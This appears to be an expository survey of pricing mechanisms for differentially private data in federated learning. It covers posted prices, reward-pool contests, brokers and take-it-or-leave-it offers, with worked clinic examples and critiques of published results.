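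At the best price, the buyer always spends half as much on data as it still loses to error (8 against 16 here). Its total cost is $3(A/2)^{2/3}S^{-1/3}$, so halving the cost takes eight times as many similar suppliers. With eight times as many clinics, the price would fall from 2 to 0.5, and each clinic's gain would shrink to a sixteenth of its current size. Setting the price 10 percent too high or too low adds only about 1 percent to the buyer's cost.

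The buyer also doesn't need to know each clinic's $c_i$, only $S$, which it can learn from one trial sale. If the clinics offer a total privacy budget of 2 at a price of 1, then $S=2$. This works if the costs are quadratic and the clinics don't offer less during the trial to push up the later price.

Raising the price means paying more for every unit, including those the clinics would have sold for less, so the firm sets a price below the one that minimizes the sum of its error loss and the clinics' privacy costs. That sum is 20 at the firm's price of 2, and its minimum is about 19, at a price of about 2.52. Of the 8 that the firm pays, the clinics keep 4 after covering their privacy costs. A firm that knew each clinic's cost could capture that gain with take-it-or-leave-it offers.

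### Other ways to post a price

Liu and Wang's server divides a total payment among suppliers instead of posting a unit price, but its best payment also grows with the cube root of the stakes. Doubling the stakes raises that payment by 26 percent. In the three-clinic game, it raises the price by 26 percent and the total payment by 59 percent. The totals differ because Liu and Wang's suppliers respond to money by providing more data as well as adding less noise, so the server's error falls much faster as it spends more.

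The server can pay clients in tokens instead of money. In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, the server publishes how many tokens each level of $\varepsilon$ earns and how many tokens a client must spend to receive the updated model. The first model is free, and each client commits to one $\varepsilon$ for the whole of training. The server can run this scheme, and steer clients above an acceptable minimum $\varepsilon$, without knowing anyone's privacy cost. But without that knowledge it cannot predict how clients will respond, so it cannot work out the cheapest way to steer them.

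With a flat price per unit of $\rho$, a supplier also gains nothing by splitting a sale, because budgets add up. Selling 0.1 twice earns the same as selling 0.2 once. A similar property matters in *Privacy Data Pricing*, where a buyer might combine several cheap, noisy answers into one accurate answer. Its basic price is proportional to one over the noise variance. Averaging ten answers with variance 10 gives one answer with variance 1, and the ten cost the same as buying that answer directly.

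Letting the buyer set the price helps make the game solvable. When sellers set prices and compete for buyers with limited budgets, a stable set of prices may not exist. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* attributes this to sellers being able to sell the same data to many buyers at once. If each seller charges a uniform price, even an approximate equilibrium with an approximation factor of 1.364 can fail to exist.

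### Share: a broker in the middle

Buyers often get data through a middleman. *Share*, a 2024 market design by Bi, Liu and colleagues, puts a broker between one buyer and many suppliers. In one of its examples, a carmaker asks a consulting firm which kind of vehicle customers would buy. The firm buys sales records from dealers, who add noise before handing them over. The buyer moves first by setting a price for the finished product, the broker then sets a price for data, and the suppliers choose their noise last.

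Each supplier chooses a fidelity $\tau_i$ between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (no noise). The broker wants $N$ records in total and takes more of them from suppliers who offer higher fidelity:

$$\chi_i=N\,\frac{\omega_i\tau_i}{\sum_j\omega_j\tau_j}.$$

Here $\chi_i$ is the number of records supplier $i$ sells, and $\omega_i$ is a weight that reflects how useful its data was in earlier deals. The quality it delivers is the number of records times their fidelity, $q_i=\chi_i\tau_i$. The broker pays $p_d$ per unit of quality, and the supplier's privacy cost is $c_iq_i^2$.

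Bi and colleagues describe this stage as a competition among suppliers and solve a set of linked equations for the fidelities. There is a shortcut. The payment and the cost both depend on fidelity only through $q_i$, so each supplier just maximises $p_dq_i-c_iq_i^2$, which gives

$$q_i=\frac{p_d}{2c_i}.$$

This is the posted-price answer with quality in place of budget. If rivals offer cleaner data, a supplier sells fewer records and raises its fidelity until its quality returns to the same value. Competition therefore determines how many records each supplier sells and how noisy they are, but doesn't affect the quality it delivers or its profit. The weights $\omega_i$ and the number of records the broker requests, $N$, don't affect quality or profit either. If $N$ doubles, every supplier halves its fidelity.

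The broker's problem is also short. Let $v$ be what the buyer pays per unit of data quality, which in Share is the product price multiplied by the accuracy the buyer requires. The broker earns $v-p_d$ on each of the $p_dS$ units that it buys, and $(v-p_d)\,p_dS$ is largest at

$$p_d=\frac v2 .$$

So the broker passes on half of what the buyer pays. Its processing cost doesn't affect this split because it depends on the number of records and the required accuracy.

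That leaves the buyer, who knows that a price of $v$ will bring a total quality of $q=vS/2$ at a cost of $vq=2q^2/S$. Its utility has two parts. One is $\theta\ln(1+\kappa q)$, which grows ever more slowly with data quality, and the other is a fixed amount for the required accuracy. It therefore maximises $\theta\ln(1+\kappa q)-2q^2/S$. In Bi and colleagues' experiment $\theta$ and $\kappa$ are both ½, and the solution is

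$$q=\sqrt{1+S/8}-1,\qquad v=\frac{2q}{S}.$$

Bi and colleagues also argue that this equilibrium is unique. Their model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's profit function. Zhang and colleagues, whose survey shares several authors with Share, caution that this may not hold in practical data markets. The solution requires less knowledge, however. The broker has to know only the buyer's price, and the buyer has to know $S$ and its own utility. The suppliers have to know more, because each must anticipate its rivals' fidelities to work out how many records it will sell.

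### The power-plant experiment

Bi and colleagues tested Share on 9,568 records from a power plant. The buyer wants to predict the plant's hourly electricity output from four measurements, and the broker sells a linear regression. They kept 568 records for validation and ranked the other 9,000 by Shapley value, which here measures how much a record contributes to the regression. They gave out the ranked records in order, 90 to each of 100 suppliers, so some suppliers had better data than others. The broker wanted 500 records and the buyer required an explained variance of 0.8. The researchers drew the privacy sensitivities $c_i$ at random between 0 and 1.

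The reported equilibrium has a product price of 0.036 and a data price of 0.014. Moving one party's choice away from equilibrium while holding the others fixed lowered that party's profit. The evaluation also compares the suppliers' equilibrium choices with two baselines, which use random and average strategies to select the data.

| | Equilibrium | Random | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product quality | 6.38 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
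| Buyer's profit | 3.255 | 2.996 | 2.997 |
| Broker's profit | 0.0999 | 0.0315 | 0.0317 |
| Average supplier's profit | 0.00050 | 0.00015 | 0.00016 |
| Welfare, as a share of the best possible | 96% | 90% | 90% |

In Share, "product quality" is the required accuracy of 0.8 multiplied by the total data quality $q$, not a measurement of the regression. The sensitivities that the researchers drew affect these results only through $S$. Setting $S$ to about 636 reproduces the table's quality of 6.38 and its profits of 3.255 for the buyer, 0.0999 for the broker and 0.00050 for the average supplier. None of these figures depends on how well a trained model predicts.

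Likewise, putting the Random column's quality of 2.01 into the formulas at the same prices gives the printed profits for the buyer and the broker. The suppliers must earn more at equilibrium, because $p_d/2c_i$ is by definition their most profitable quality at a given price. The table therefore illustrates what the model implies but does not test the model.

The prices and the profits also come from different runs. At the stated parameters, a product quality of 6.38 implies a product price of 0.0313, not 0.036. The plots that accompany the price of 0.036 show a buyer's profit near 1.11, but the table lists 3.26.

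The welfare figures need correcting too. Welfare is the sum of everyone's profits, because payments between the parties cancel out. The printed profits add up to 3.405 at equilibrium and 3.043 for Random. If the equilibrium reaches 96 percent of the best possible welfare, Random reaches 86 percent, not 90.

A constant also inflates both percentages. Of the buyer's 3.26, 2.65 is utility from the required accuracy, $\tfrac12\ln(1+250\times0.8)$, which the buyer would receive however bad the data was. Without that constant, the equilibrium achieves 84 percent of the best possible welfare and the baselines about 44 percent. Letting suppliers choose their own quality therefore matters more than Bi and colleagues report, and the market is further from the best outcome than they report.

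### What the broker costs

If the buyer in this experiment dealt with the suppliers directly, it would post a price of $q/S$ to get a total quality of $q$ and pay $q^2/S$, half of what the same quality costs through the broker. Its best choice would then be $q=\sqrt{1+S/4}-1$. The table leaves out the constant 2.65.

| | With the broker | Without the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid to suppliers | 0.0125 | 0.0183 |
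| Total data quality | 7.97 | 11.65 |
| Buyer's payment | 0.200 | 0.213 |
| Buyer's gain from the data | 0.604 | 0.747 |
| Broker's profit | 0.100 | 0 |
| All suppliers' profit | 0.050 | 0.107 |
| Combined gain | 0.753 | 0.854 |

The buyer spends about the same and gets 46 percent more quality. The buyer's gain rises by 24 percent, and the suppliers' profit more than doubles. The combined gain reaches 95 percent of the best possible, which would require a total quality of 16.9.

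Economists call the problem double marginalization. The buyer holds its price down to save money, and the broker then holds down the price it pays suppliers. The buyer could avoid the second markdown by paying the broker a flat fee and setting the suppliers' price itself. In Share, the broker's processing cost is almost zero, about 0.000008 at the stated parameters. A real broker may earn its share by finding suppliers or checking their data, but the model gives no value to either service.

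Bai, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer*, measured the same loss in crowdsourcing, where an employer hires workers through a platform. In their example, a completed task is worth 4 and succeeds half the time, and each of two workers has a private cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The employer expects 1.33 when dealing with the workers directly and 0.77 when going through the platform, a loss of 42 percent. For a common class of cost distributions, this loss vanishes as the number of workers grows, because a single task needs only one worker and competition lowers the price. In Share, by contrast, every supplier sells something at a cost that rises with the amount sold, and the broker's markdown stays at one half however many suppliers there are.

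The markdowns also explain why Bi and colleagues found that welfare falls slightly as more suppliers join. They attribute the decline to more strategic gaming among the participants, but the suppliers in their model don't affect one another's quality or profit. The whole welfare shortfall comes from the buyer and the broker, and the formulas reproduce the decline without any gaming among suppliers.

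### How noisy the traded data is

Share converts a supplier's privacy budget into fidelity with the formula

$$\tau=\frac2\pi\,\mathrm{arcsec}(w\varepsilon+1),$$

where $w$ is a weight. The supplier whose choice Bi and colleagues plot has an equilibrium fidelity of 0.001. Solving the formula for that value gives $w\varepsilon\approx0.0000012$.

If $w=1$, the records the broker buys are almost pure noise. Bi and colleagues add Laplace noise to each record with a scale equal to the range of the data divided by $\varepsilon$, so the scale here is about 800,000 times the range. The broker buys 500 records, but it would need more than a trillion for a simple average to have a typical error as small as the range itself, and even that average would be useless.

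Most of the other records are not much better. A total quality of 7.97 over 500 records gives an average fidelity of 0.016, which corresponds to $w\varepsilon\approx0.0003$ and a noise scale of about 3,200 times the range.

Choosing a different $w$ doesn't solve the problem. For a fidelity of 0.001 to correspond to a moderate $\varepsilon$ of 1, $w$ would have to be about a millionth. The formula would then give a fidelity of only 0.003 at $\varepsilon=10$, which protects very little privacy.

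No regression could plausibly reach an explained variance of 0.8 on such data, and under Share's rules the trade fails if the product misses the required accuracy. The equations allow this because they treat the required accuracy as a fixed input, unaffected by noise. Suppliers would have to be about 800 times less sensitive to privacy loss for the records to average even half of full fidelity at these settings. A usable version of the model would need an error term that depends on the noise, as $A/\sum\rho_i$ does.

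None of this affects the running time, which Bi and colleagues measured on a million synthetic records with up to 10,000 suppliers. Finding the equilibrium takes at most about a second, while recomputing the Shapley values for the weights takes hours. The weights don't change any price or profit in the model, so a buyer could skip that step.

### When suppliers do affect one another

The suppliers in Share can ignore each other's effect on their profits only because of the cost function. Bi and colleagues also consider a cost of $c_i\chi_i\tau_i^2$, in which each record has its own privacy cost. The supplier's profit is then $\chi_i\tau_i(p_d-c_i\tau_i)$. The number of records $\chi_i$ depends on every supplier's fidelity and no longer drops out, so with 100 suppliers there are 100 linked equations.

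Their solution is a mean-field approximation, which treats the weighted average of all fidelities as a fixed number that no single supplier can move. Each supplier's sales are then proportional to its own fidelity, and its profit is proportional to $p_d\tau_i^2-c_i\tau_i^3$. This peaks at

$$\tau_i=\frac{2p_d}{3c_i}.$$

Identical suppliers make a good test, because the exact answer is then easy to find. With $m$ of them it is

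$$\tau=\frac{2m-1}{3m-1}\cdot\frac{p_d}{c}.$$

The approximation puts the multiplier of $p_d/c$ at 0.667, while the exact multiplier is 0.600 with two suppliers, 0.655 with ten and 0.666 with a hundred. When suppliers differ, each one's exact best response still lies between $p_d/2c_i$, which it would choose with no rivals, and $2p_d/3c_i$. The approximation therefore overstates any supplier's fidelity by at most a third, and it is very accurate with many suppliers of similar size.

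Bi and colleagues' own error bound is much weaker. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so they scale the weights down until the error in the average fidelity is at most about $1/m$. But this also shrinks the average itself to at most $2/(3m^2)$. With 100 suppliers, the bound allows an error about 150 times as large as the average, so it does not ensure accuracy.

Mean-field methods are common in this field because in many games every supplier affects every other. *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning* (2026) describes one in which each client picks the noise on its own update and cares about the shared model. Every client's noise enters the average that all the others receive, so computing the exact equilibrium is intractable for realistic numbers of clients. Bo, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Data Pricing*, extend Share's chain of buyer, broker and suppliers to prices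 that change over time. Each supplier's data quality drifts towards the market average, subject to random shocks. Their solution is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, in which each of the three levels has a small bound on how much anyone there could gain by deviating.

The approximation is safer for the suppliers than for the buyer. One supplier among thousands can reasonably treat the average as fixed, but when the buyer changes its offer, all the suppliers respond at once. In Liu and Wang's model, the server divides its payment according to each supplier's share of the total contribution, and the formula for the best payment holds that total constant. But a larger payment raises every supplier's contribution, and so the total, which weakens the incentive each dollar provides. A server that accounted for this would generally choose a different payment.

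## Sharing a fixed reward among competing suppliers

A posted price fixes what the buyer pays per unit of privacy budget and leaves the total bill open. A reward pool fixes the total bill and leaves the price per unit open. The buyer announces a total reward $R$, and supplier $i$ receives

$$p_i=R\,\frac{\rho_i}{\rho_1+\cdots+\rho_n},$$

so its payment depends on its rivals' budgets as well as its own. The firm in the two-clinic game used a pool, but its clinics had only two budgets to choose from. If they could sell any amount, the pool of 10 thousand dollars would attract a budget of 0.25 from each.

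A pool also suits suppliers whose privacy cost is linear. At a posted price, such a supplier sells either nothing or everything it has. In a pool, each extra unit it sells lowers the payment per unit, so it sells an amount in between. Hu and Gong solve their model for the linear cost $\nu_i\rho_i$.

### How one supplier responds

Hu and Gong's server first publishes the goal of the training, the kind of data it needs, the loss function, the sharing rule and $R$. Each supplier then chooses $\rho_i$ to maximise

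$$U_i=R\,\frac{\rho_i}{\rho_i+Q}-\nu_i\rho_i,$$

where $Q$ is the total budget that its rivals sell. One more unit of budget raises the payment at a rate of $RQ/(\rho_i+Q)^2$. The supplier keeps selling until that rate falls to $\nu_i$, which gives

$$\rho_i=\sqrt{\frac{RQ}{\nu_i}}-Q .$$

The very first unit would earn $R/Q$. If that is no more than $\nu_i$, the formula gives zero or less and the supplier stays out. (Hu and Gong write $-\infty$ for the budget of a supplier who stays out, but the payment rule only makes sense with zero.)

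With a reward pool of 10 and a unit cost of 1, a supplier sells 2.16 if its rivals sell 1 in total, 2.5 if they sell 2.5, 2.07 if they sell 5, and nothing if they sell 10 or more. When competition increases, a supplier sells more if it outsells all its rivals combined and cuts back if they outsell it.

### Who takes part

In equilibrium, every supplier's choice has to be a best response at the same time. Let $S$ be the set of suppliers who take part, $k$ their number and $P$ their total budget. Adding up their $k$ stopping conditions gives $R(k-1)/P=\sum_{j\in S}\nu_j$. So the pool ends up paying a price per unit of

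$$\bar p=\frac RP=\frac{\sum_{j\in S}\nu_j}{k-1},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho_i=P\Big(1-\frac{\nu_i}{\bar p}\Big).$$

This is a rearranged form of Hu and Gong's equilibrium formula. The bracketed term is supplier $i$'s share of the pool, and the supplier's net gain is $R$ times the square of that share.

What remains is to find $S$. Hu and Gong adapt a procedure from Yang, Xue and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing to Smartphones*, where phone owners divide a pool in proportion to the time they spend collecting sensor readings. It works as follows:

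1. Sort the suppliers by unit cost and start with the two cheapest. Together they would set a price of $\nu_1+\nu_2$.
2. Compare the next supplier's unit cost with the current price. If the cost is lower, the supplier joins, and the price falls to its new value of $\sum\nu_j/(k-1)$.
3. Stop at the first supplier whose cost is too high. Everyone after it stays out too.

Suppose $R=10$ and three clinics have unit costs of 1, 1 and 1.5. The first two alone would set a price of 2, which is above the third clinic's cost, so the third joins and the price becomes $3.5/2=1.75$. The total privacy budget is $10/1.75=5.71$. If the third clinic's cost were 4 instead, it would drop out because its cost would exceed the price of 2 set by the other two.

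| | Third clinic's cost is 1.5 | Third clinic's cost is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets sold | 2.45, 2.45, 0.82 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 |
| Total budget | 5.71 | 5 |
| Price per unit | 1.75 | 2 |
| Payments | 4.29, 4.29, 1.43 | 5, 5, 0 |
| Net gains | 1.84, 1.84, 0.20 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 |

Without the procedure, the equilibrium formula would give the third clinic a budget of −1.11. The budgets in the table are stable. In the first column, the gain of a clinic with a unit cost of 1 would fall from 1.84 to 1.69 if it sold one unit more, and to 1.62 if it sold one unit less.

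The price per unit doesn't depend on $R$, so neither does who participates. Doubling $R$ doubles every participant's privacy budget, but no reward is large enough to attract a clinic with a cost of 4 while two others have costs of 1. This could matter a lot to a buyer of medical data, because if the clinics with the highest costs have the most sensitive patients, the model will never learn from those patients.

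In *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026) state that, with three players, the one with the highest cost drops out if its cost exceeds the other two players' costs combined. They also study a coordinator who can tell some of the players what the prize is worth. To strengthen those players against outsiders, the coordinator should tell each one a value proportional to the square root of its cost, so players with higher costs are told higher values.

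A buyer could borrow the idea by giving extra credit to suppliers with higher costs. If the firm counted each unit from the third clinic as 2.8 units when dividing the pool, that clinic would sell 0.35 units and the other two would sell 2.43 each. The total would rise from 5 to 5.21, and the firm would get data from all three clinics for the same 10. But the firm has to know the clinics' costs to set the weights.

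### What competition does to the price

If all $n$ suppliers have the same unit cost $\nu$, the formula reduces to

$$\bar p=\frac{n}{n-1}\,\nu .$$

With two suppliers, the buyer pays each one twice its unit cost. The multiple falls to 1.5 with three suppliers, 1.11 with ten and 1.01 with a hundred. Together the suppliers keep $1/n$ of the pool as profit, so with ten suppliers, 90 percent of the buyer's money covers privacy costs. At the best posted price with quadratic costs, suppliers kept half of what the buyer paid, regardless of their number.

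This effect depends on the suppliers competing. If every clinic halved its budget, each would receive the same payment while giving up half as much privacy, and the buyer would pay the full 10 for half the data. A single supplier could collect the whole pool with an arbitrarily small budget, so Yang and colleagues assume at least two suppliers and prove that at least two always take part. A buyer who suspects collusion could refuse to pay unless the total budget reaches a minimum.

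Adding a player to this kind of game raises total spending, but each player's own spending may rise or fall, according to the abstract of *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006). Suppose two clinics with unit costs of 1 and 3 share a pool of 10 and sell privacy budgets of 1.88 and 0.63. If a third clinic with a cost of 3 joins, the low-cost clinic raises its budget to 2.04 to keep its large share, and the two high-cost clinics sell 0.41 each.

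The unit in which the buyer measures shares also affects the price it pays for $\rho$. If it divides the pool in proportion to $\varepsilon$ instead of $\rho$, using the conversion $\rho=\varepsilon^2/2$, each share is proportional to $\sqrt\rho$, so selling four times as much $\rho$ only doubles a supplier's weight in the division. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the economic literature, gives the formula for identical players when shares depend on a power of effort. With a power of one half, each supplier sells half as much $\rho$ as it would under the original rule, so the buyer would pay twice as much per unit of $\rho$.

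### The economics of contests

Economists call the reward pool a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who published the model in 1980. Several players spend money to win a prize, and each player's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Corchón's examples include political advertising, lawsuits and lobbying. Corchón notes that the "chance of winning" can also be read as a share of the prize, which turns the contest into a reward pool. Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants*, solved the case of many unequal players well before computer scientists began using the model to pay for data.

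In much of that literature, the players' spending is wasted. Corchón points out that a planner who cares about welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights, but might subsidise a contest whose entrants produce something useful. A data buyer is in the second situation, because what suppliers spend is the privacy budget it wants. Suppliers still lose privacy, though, and the buyer has no reason to consider that loss beyond what it has to pay them.

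Recent papers on federated learning use the same contest to buy other things. *A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2025) has data owners choose how much data to contribute and arrives at the same total, $(k-1)R/\sum\nu_j$. Xie, Zhang and Yin (2025) call theirs a Tullock contest in *CoSIFL*. Their clients earn shares according to how many records they process per step, weighted by how typical their data is and how reliably they report a corrupted model. Clients also add privacy noise, but their payoff has no privacy term, so they earn nothing by adding less noise. A buyer who wants cleaner data has to include the privacy budget in the sharing rule. Yuan and Wang do so, with a reward that the server resets every round.

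Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, studied such contests in the laboratory with 144 Purdue University undergraduates, paired at random for 20 rounds of each type of contest. In the version that resembles a reward pool, each pair split a prize of 100 tokens in proportion to performance, which was effort multiplied by a random number. The cost of effort rose with its square. Average effort exceeded the equilibrium prediction both when the random numbers varied little (45.2 against 34.6) and when they varied more (42.4 against 31.1).

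The students put in about a third more effort than the theory predicts and earned about 28 percent less. A buyer might likewise receive more privacy budget than the formula predicts, at least from inexperienced suppliers. But Cason and colleagues note that several earlier shared-prize experiments without the random numbers found behaviour close to equilibrium. Students spending tokens may also behave differently from clinics with lawyers.

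The same experiment included a lottery, in which one player won the whole prize with a probability equal to the share it would otherwise have received. The two contests have the same equilibrium for players who don't mind risk, yet effort in the lottery was higher still, at 51.3 and 46.1. However, an earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that a buyer should be cautious about paying only one winner. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, found that sharing the prize led to more entrants and higher total achievement than giving all of it to the best performer, because it discouraged weaker entrants less.

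### Choosing the size of the pool

The suppliers' side of Hu and Gong's model holds up well. The buyer's side has more problems. Its payoff is the value of the model's accuracy minus the reward:

$$U_b=\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big[1+\exp\Big(-\frac1k\sum_{i\in S}\ln\Big(1+\frac{1}{X_iR}\Big)\Big)\Big]-R,\qquad X_i=\frac{m^2}{2d\eta^2T}\cdot\frac{\rho_i}{R}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the value of a perfectly accurate model. The accuracy term comes from the convergence bound for noisy training, with $m$ records per supplier, $d$ parameters, step size $\eta$ and $T$ rounds. Since each $\rho_i$ is proportional to $R$, $X_i$ doesn't change with the size of the pool.

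Hu and Gong show that this payoff is strictly concave in $R$. They argue that a unique best reward exists, which the server can find by bisection, because the payoff approaches 0 as $R$ approaches 0 and falls without limit as $R$ grows. The first limit is actually $\lambda/2$, the value the formula gives to random guessing, because the noise swamps the data as $R$ shrinks and the exponential term vanishes. The argument does work for Yang and colleagues, whose platform earns exactly 0 when it offers nothing.

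The correction matters because a buyer who already has $\lambda/2$ for free may do best by paying nothing. For a small pool, the exponential term is roughly $R$ times the geometric mean of the $X_i$ (the $k$th root of their product). The first dollar therefore buys $\lambda/2$ times that mean in accuracy, and a positive reward is best only if

$$\frac\lambda2\,(X_1X_2\cdots X_k)^{1/k}>1 .$$

Hu and Gong's simulation settings violate this condition once there are about a thousand identical suppliers. With $\lambda=20$, $d=1{,}000$, $\eta=0.1$, $T=500$ and $m=1{,}000$, $n$ identical suppliers with a unit cost of 1 have $X=100(n-1)/n^2$. The table shows the best pool for different numbers of suppliers.

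| Suppliers | Best pool | Accuracy | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 97% | 18.8 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 95% | 18.0 |
| 100 | 2.17 | 84% | 14.7 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 10.0 |

According to the formula, a buyer with a thousand willing suppliers should pay them nothing and guess at random, and a buyer with a hundred should turn away all but two. These absurd results arise because noise from different suppliers never cancels out in the accuracy formula.

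Adding an expensive supplier can also lower the predicted accuracy. In the earlier example with a reward pool of 10 and two clinics at a unit cost of 1, under the same simulation settings, a third clinic with a cost of 1.99 just qualifies and sells a privacy budget of 0.013. Its very noisy updates reduce the predicted accuracy to 91 percent. If its cost is 2.01, it stays out and the predicted accuracy is 99.8 percent. Part of this effect is real, because Hu and Gong's server takes a plain average instead of weighting each update by its privacy budget.

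### What the simulations varied and found

Hu and Gong computed the equilibrium for simulated users and did not train a model. They drew each user's unit cost at random between 1 and a maximum, $\nu_{\max}$. In one set of runs they kept $\nu_{\max}$ at 5 and raised the number of users from 100 to 1,000. In the other they kept 1,000 users and raised $\nu_{\max}$ from 2 to 10. They report these patterns:

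| | More users | A wider range of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Number who take part | rises | falls |
| Buyer's payoff | rises, ever more slowly | falls |
| Average user's payoff | falls | rises |

The first row agrees with the formulas, which also show that few users take part. With costs spread evenly between 1 and 5, about 8 of 100 users join, or about 23 of 1,000. With 1,000 users, about 46 join if the highest cost is 2, and about 16 if it is 10. Most users sell nothing because a few dozen low-cost suppliers are enough to push the price below everyone else's cost.

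The second row does not agree. For evenly spread costs and the best pool in each case, the buyer's payoff under the printed formula falls from about 17.5 with 100 users to 16.3 with 1,000, but Hu and Gong report a rise. Widening the range of costs from 2 to 10 raises the payoff from about 14.7 to 16.6, but they report a fall. Both mismatches occur because the buyer is better off with fewer participants under this formula.

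The reported patterns are sensible, and Yang and colleagues found the same two in simulations that varied the number of users over the same range and the maximum cost from 1 to 10. But the platform's payoff in Yang and colleagues' model adds up the users' contributions, so extra participants do help the platform. Hu and Gong's plots probably come from a calculation that differs from their printed formula.

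### A payoff that fits the pool

The error formula $A/\sum\rho_i$, for a server that weights suppliers by their budgets, removes these problems and makes the buyer's choice much simpler. The total budget is $P=R/\bar p$, so the buyer minimises

$$\frac{A\,\bar p}{R}+R,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad R=\sqrt{A\,\bar p}.$$

At the best pool size, the buyer's loss from error equals the amount it pays. In the example with costs of 1, 1 and 1.5, a pool of 10 is best when the stakes $A$ are about 57, and quadrupling $A$ only doubles the best pool.

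Adding suppliers now helps the buyer by lowering $\bar p$. With identical suppliers, going from two to an unlimited number cuts the buyer's total cost by 29 percent, and going from two to ten already cuts it by 25 percent. So a buyer who has found ten similar suppliers gains little from recruiting more, as long as those ten compete with one another.

As with a posted price, the buyer can learn what it needs from one small trial. Dividing the trial reward by the total budget that suppliers offer gives $\bar p$, which is the same for any pool size if costs are linear. Suppliers could again profit by offering less budget in the trial, since this raises $\bar p$ and leads the buyer to announce a larger pool.

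## Setting a privacy level as well as a price

With a posted price or a reward pool, the buyer controls the money and the suppliers decide how much privacy budget to sell. The buyer can also set the privacy level. It can offer a supplier a fixed payment for a specific privacy budget, refuse data that is noisier than a set limit, or promise to add noise itself so that suppliers don't have to. In each case the supplier accepts or declines instead of choosing an amount, which usually benefits the buyer.

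### One budget for one payment

The three clinics in the posted-price example have privacy costs of $c_i\rho_i^2$, with $c=0.5$, 1 and 1, and the stakes are $A=64$. At the best posted price, they sold a total budget of 4 and the firm's cost was 24. Suppose instead that the firm knows each clinic's privacy cost and makes each one a take-it-or-leave-it offer of one payment for one budget. A clinic accepts if the payment covers its privacy cost, so the firm pays $c_i\rho_i^2$, plus a cent to break the tie.

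The firm first works out the cheapest way to buy a total budget of $P$. It should buy from each clinic in proportion to $1/c_i$, because the last unit then costs the same everywhere. With $S=\sum 1/(2c_i)=2$ as before, the payments add up to $P^2/2S$. The firm therefore minimises

$$\frac AP+\frac{P^2}{2S},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad P^3=AS .$$

Here $P^3=128$, so $P=5.04$. The first clinic sells 2.52 for a payment of 3.17, and the other two sell 1.26 each for 1.59.

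| | Best posted price | Same offer to every clinic | Personal offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 4 | 4.58 | 5.04 |
| Loss to error | 16 | 13.98 | 12.70 |
| Payments | 8 | 6.99 | 6.35 |
| Buyer's total cost | 24 | 20.97 | 19.05 |
| Clinics' combined gain | 4 | 1.16 | 0 |

The firm pays the clinics exactly their privacy costs, so its total cost is the error loss plus those costs. Personal offers therefore reach the social optimum of 19.05, but the clinics gain nothing. The firm saves 21 percent compared with the best posted price, whatever the values of $A$ and $c_i$.

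The middle column shows a cruder version that requires less knowledge. The firm offers every clinic 2.33 for a privacy budget of 1.53, and this payment just covers the cost to the two more sensitive clinics. Even this offer beats the posted price in this example.

With these offers, a small error in the firm's estimate of a supplier's cost can lose that supplier entirely. Suppose the first clinic's cost is 5 percent higher than the firm believed. The clinic would lose 3.33 in privacy for a payment of 3.17, so it refuses. The firm is left with a total budget of 2.52 and a cost of 28.6, which is worse than under the posted price, where the same clinic would have sold about 5 percent less. The firm can guard against this by overpaying. Adding 10 percent to every payment costs 0.63, and the firm could add up to 78 percent before the posted price became cheaper.

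### Suppliers who want the model too

Some suppliers would share data without payment because they benefit from the result, as patients do when a study leads to a better treatment. Ioannidis and Loiseau model this case. Each person has public features, such as age and weight, and a private number, such as a test result. An analyst wants a linear model that predicts the number from the features. Each person chooses the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of the noise they add to their number. The number also varies by chance, with variance $\sigma^2$, so its precision is $\lambda_i=1/(\sigma^2+\sigma_i^2)$. Each person minimises $c_i(\lambda_i)+f(\lambda)$, where $c_i$ is their privacy cost, $\lambda$ is the list of everyone's precisions, and $f$ is the cost of an inaccurate model, which is the same for everyone.

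The game has a potential function, a single function that tracks everyone's incentives:

$$\Phi(\lambda)=\sum_i c_i(\lambda_i)+f(\lambda).$$

When one person changes their precision, $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as that person's own cost, so a Nash equilibrium is a minimum of $\Phi$. Since $\Phi$ is strictly convex wherever $f$ is finite, it has only one such minimum, and the game has only one equilibrium in which the analyst learns the model. There are also trivial equilibria when the model has two or more parameters. If nobody contributes, one person's data cannot determine the model, so nobody gains by being the first to share. A few people who contribute whatever others do remove these equilibria, provided their features vary enough.

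The useful equilibrium is still inefficient. The cost to the whole group is $\sum c_i+nf$, but $\Phi$ includes $f$ only once, because each person ignores how their precision benefits the other $n-1$. Suppose privacy costs have the form $c_i\lambda^k$ and $f$ is the sum of the variances of the model's parameters. To reach the group's optimum, everyone would have to multiply their precision by $n^{1/(k+1)}$, if they can give that much. Ioannidis and Loiseau prove that the group's cost at equilibrium is at most $n^{1/(k+1)}$ times the optimum. With 100 people, that is a factor of 10 for linear costs and 4.6 for quadratic ones. The actual factor can be smaller. It is 3.1 for 100 identical people with quadratic costs who are estimating an average. Measuring inaccuracy by the squared entries of the covariance matrix raises the bound to $n^{2/(k+2)}$, or 21.5 for 100 people with linear costs.

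Roussillon and colleagues extended the game to people who don't know one another's features. They found a bound of the same form and showed that it cannot be improved, because some games come arbitrarily close to it. They also derived a general rate for the slow improvement that the earlier examples with linear and quadratic costs showed. With identical people, costs of $\lambda^k$ and $f$ measured in units of variance, each person's precision falls as $n^{-2/(k+1)}$, so the variance falls only as

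$$n^{-(k-1)/(k+1)} .$$

The exponent is 1/2 for cubic costs and 9/11 for $k=10$, compared with 1 for people who don't adjust their noise.

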